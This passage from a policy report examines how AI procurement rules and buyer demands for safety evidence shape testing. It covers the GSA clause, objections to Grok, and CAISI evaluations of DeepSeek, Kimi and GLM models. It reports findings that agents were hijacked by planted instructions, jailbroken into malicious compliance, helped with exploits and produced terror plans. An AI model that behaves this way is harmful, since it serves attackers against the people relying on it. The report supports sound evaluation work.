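Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to earlier drafts of the GSA AI clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The complaints included the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the rules on "unbiased AI". The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents vendors, warned that needlessly burdensome terms could drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies less secure. GSA then dropped most of the language on unbiased AI and exempted tools that contractors use only internally, but it kept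 the government's right to assess models.

### Other governments and company buyers

Some other governments have their own tools. In March 2025, a community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for AI contracts, with a full version for systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act and a lighter one for the rest. Using the clauses is voluntary, but they bind the seller once both sides have signed. The UK's 2025 procurement note on AI includes optional questions for public bodies to ask bidders about their use of AI. Under California's 2024 guidelines, state departments had to assess the risks of generative AI before buying it, and bidders had to declare it on a form.

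The evidence on company buyers is mostly indirect. Makers of enterprise agents favour data-security certificates over safety results, which suggests that corporate customers ask for the certificates. One company employee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often happen only if they help the business or a regulator demands them. Customers who asked about prompt injection would therefore give providers a reason to test for it.

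### The objections to Grok

A missing evaluation is rarely the only reason to oppose a purchase. On 28 August 2025, for example, Public Citizen (2025) and a coalition of more than 30 groups asked the Office of Management and Budget to keep Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, out of federal agencies. Most of their letter concerned hate speech, false statements and political bias, including an episode in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". But they argued that the lack of any public safety information was enough on its own to disqualify Grok.

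That argument had several weaknesses. xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, eight days before the letter. The groups also complained that no evaluation of Grok had been published "as required" by M-25-21 and M-25-22. M-25-22 directs agencies to test products but does not require them to publish the results, and it did not yet apply to new solicitations.

The groups also wrote that no language model should be trusted for federal use until Congress passed robust regulation, so a good evaluation of Grok might not have satisfied them. Axios (2025) noted that most of the groups opposed many of President Trump's policies. That is a reason to check whether the groups would apply the same standard to other models, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

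By February 2026 the main objection had changed. Grok had produced sexual images of women and children, which Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026) treated as proof that xAI could not control a severe and foreseeable risk. The coalition asked OMB to suspend Grok and to allow further use only if xAI provided its safety tests, attack results and risk assessments. This request is a better model for other buyers than the one in the first letter, because it names the documents that would fill the evaluation gap.

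Government staff had raised concerns much earlier. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relied largely on unnamed sources, reports that the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok during the Biden administration. The office's reasons included weak safeguards, training data that was hard to trace, and too little effort by xAI to find weaknesses by attacking its own system. In November 2024 a classified National Security Agency review found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with other models, including Claude.

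Other objections had nothing to do with testing. In 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Musk's companies might benefit improperly from data he had obtained while working for the government (MeriTalk), which would be a serious problem even if Grok had passed every safety test.

In March 2026, Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary again, this time about a reported agreement to use Grok in classified systems. She raised the risks of leaks and of "data poisoning", in which somebody corrupts the data a model relies on. She also asked whether the Pentagon had tested Grok at all, as it normally would when buying equipment. This is a fair question for the buyer because M-25-22 doesn't cover national security systems, so the public can't assume that its testing rules applied.

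GSA, at least, had tested Grok. Its staff found a "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", according to the Journal. GSA replied that it had followed its established procedures. At the time, largely because of safety concerns, it was keeping Grok off USAi, a platform where federal employees try out models. The site nevertheless displayed xAI's logo.

The words "unguarded configurations" suggest that GSA could have allowed Grok with additional filters or for selected tasks. Officials also found that Grok was good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A model can be a reasonable choice for that work even if it is a poor choice for answering the public's questions.

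The objections did not stop the purchase. In July 2025, xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Common Dreams, agencies can also buy Grok until March 2027 under a separate deal with GSA. Missing evaluations appear to have influenced the Pentagon's refusal under Biden. Later disputes were mainly about what Grok had done and what the government's own tests had found.

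### The evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi

The American government filled some of the evaluation gaps for Chinese models itself. In 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three of DeepSeek's open-weight models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

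BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. When the testers used jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

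The hijacking result is the most important for a company that wants to build an agent, because the company would be the victim. The jailbreaking result matters most to people a criminal might harm with the model's help. The political result would worry a news organisation or a school but hardly affects a firm that only wants the model to sort invoices. A buyer who sees only the word "risky" can't tell which of these risks applies to them.

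CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model while performing about as well. If that held for the buyer's own tasks, the buyer could refuse DeepSeek without paying more or losing performance, so even a modest security concern would justify refusing it. A buyer that needs to run a model on its own computers would have to compare DeepSeek with other open-weight models instead.

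The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes the evaluation as part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, which calls for federal evaluation of foreign AI. The commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, warned that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but a buyer should rely on the figures more than on the political language, and look for tests by someone with no stake in the rivalry between the US and China.

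Some refusals came before these tests. Texas barred DeepSeek from government devices in January 2025 because it feared China would collect users' data. A good result on a jailbreaking test would not have addressed that concern, but running a downloaded copy on the buyer's own computers might, because the data would not go to DeepSeek.

CAISI's reports on later models are more varied. In November 2025 it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released (CAISI). In 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits or carry out cyberattacks.

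CAISI had mixed findings on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models, and they let it help with exploits. But it appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. A company worried about hijacked agents would miss this difference if it treated all Chinese models alike.

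National origin still affects what American agencies can buy. M-25-22 makes it policy to use as much American AI as the law allows. GSA's clause sets requirements on foreign control, but contractors do not have to pass these down to suppliers of "fully open" models, whose code and training data are public. The exception does not cover models with only public weights. Fears about espionage or dependence on a rival may justify these rules, but a safety evaluation cannot show that a model meets them. An agency that rejects a model under these rules should tell the developer that this is the reason, so that the developer doesn't pay for an evaluation that could not change the decision.

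### The case for buying on evidence

Buyers can set requirements faster than Congress can pass laws. The GSA clause took effect without a vote in Congress, while federal bills on AI testing are still far from becoming law. A contract can also cover matters that frontier-model laws leave out, such as whether a browser agent leaks one company's accounts. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement the first line of defence for responsible AI in the public sector.

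Scoring safety evidence can also reward a provider that tests. If evidence carries 20% of the marks, a developer that pays for an outside evaluation earns marks for it, even when a rival that skipped the evaluation offers a lower price.

A large buyer can obtain tests that smaller ones can't. If GSA assesses a model once and shares the results with every agency, none of them has to repeat the work. Buyers outside the government benefit only if GSA also publishes what it finds. M-25-22 protects an agency's right to disclose test results internally but gives it no right to publish them. Contracts should at least allow agencies to publish the model version, the risk they tested for and a summary of the result.

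### The case against

Evidence requirements favour established companies, which can spread the cost over more contracts. If an audit costs $300,000, the lowest estimate that Brundage and colleagues gave, it adds $3,000 to each contract for a company with 100 contracts and $150,000 for a start-up with two. Buyers can reduce the problem by demanding expensive evaluations only for dangerous uses, such as an agent that controls a power station, where even a start-up should have to pay for proper tests.

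A requirement can also become a formality. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) reports that the American government relies on independent assessors to check the security of the cloud services it uses, but that the companies being assessed pay those assessors. An AI buyer that accepts any certificate will probably also end up relying on evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate. It would do better to ask the questions about payment, access and publication that apply to any evaluator, and to check a sample of the results itself.

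Another danger is that buyers punish models whose faults they know. In November 2026, FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* described an investigation by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office. All four chatbots gave information that the office said could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. A buyer that rejected all four would be left with models the office had not tested, some of which may well be worse.

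The result is still a good reason to ask the four providers what they have fixed. But the buyer should not score an untested rival as safe just because nobody has found anything wrong with it. The buyer can estimate the rival's risk from similar models, or run the same test on it before comparing it with the other four.

Governments may also use their purchasing power for purposes other than safety. In early 2026 the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use the company's model for "all lawful purposes" (Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*). According to the Journal, xAI had accepted that wording. Yet Anthropic later received a far higher grade than xAI for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index. A developer watching these events would have learned that contract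 terms could matter more than the quality of its tests.

### Whether buyers have changed what providers test

None of the American cases shows a developer adding a safety test to win or keep a contract. Grok stayed off one government platform because of safety concerns, but xAI kept its Pentagon contract and its GSA deal. The GSA clause is too new to judge. There would be good evidence that buyers influence testing if a developer began testing for a particular risk after buyers started to score it, while similar developers that didn't sell to those buyers made no change.

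Car safety is a somewhat encouraging precedent. In 1964 Congress told GSA to set safety standards for the cars the government bought. Regulators later drew on those standards when they wrote the first federal safety rules for all new cars. Government purchasing gave them requirements that manufacturers had already worked with, but extending the protection to everyone required a law.

Cars are an easier case because an inspector can see whether a vehicle has a padded dashboard. Cloud security is closer to AI because the buyer has to trust an assessor's judgement about a complicated system that keeps changing. Government rules created demand for outside assessments of cloud security, but not for assessors paid by someone other than the seller.

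Cheap offers can also weaken a buyer's position. Dudley describes how the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave the government in the early 2020s had hidden costs, and sees the same pattern in AI. Under GSA's deal for Grok, each agency pays 42 cents. At that price an agency may not bother to compare products carefully, and by the time the price goes up its staff may depend on the product. An agency should demand the same evidence for a nearly free product as for an expensive one, because a product's price has no bearing on how much harm it could do.

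Even successful purchasing rules leave many people unprotected. Someone who uses a free chatbot at home has no contract to negotiate and no way to test it. Providers can also sell governments a version with stronger safeguards and leave the public version unchanged. A victim of fraud committed with an AI model may never have bought an AI product.
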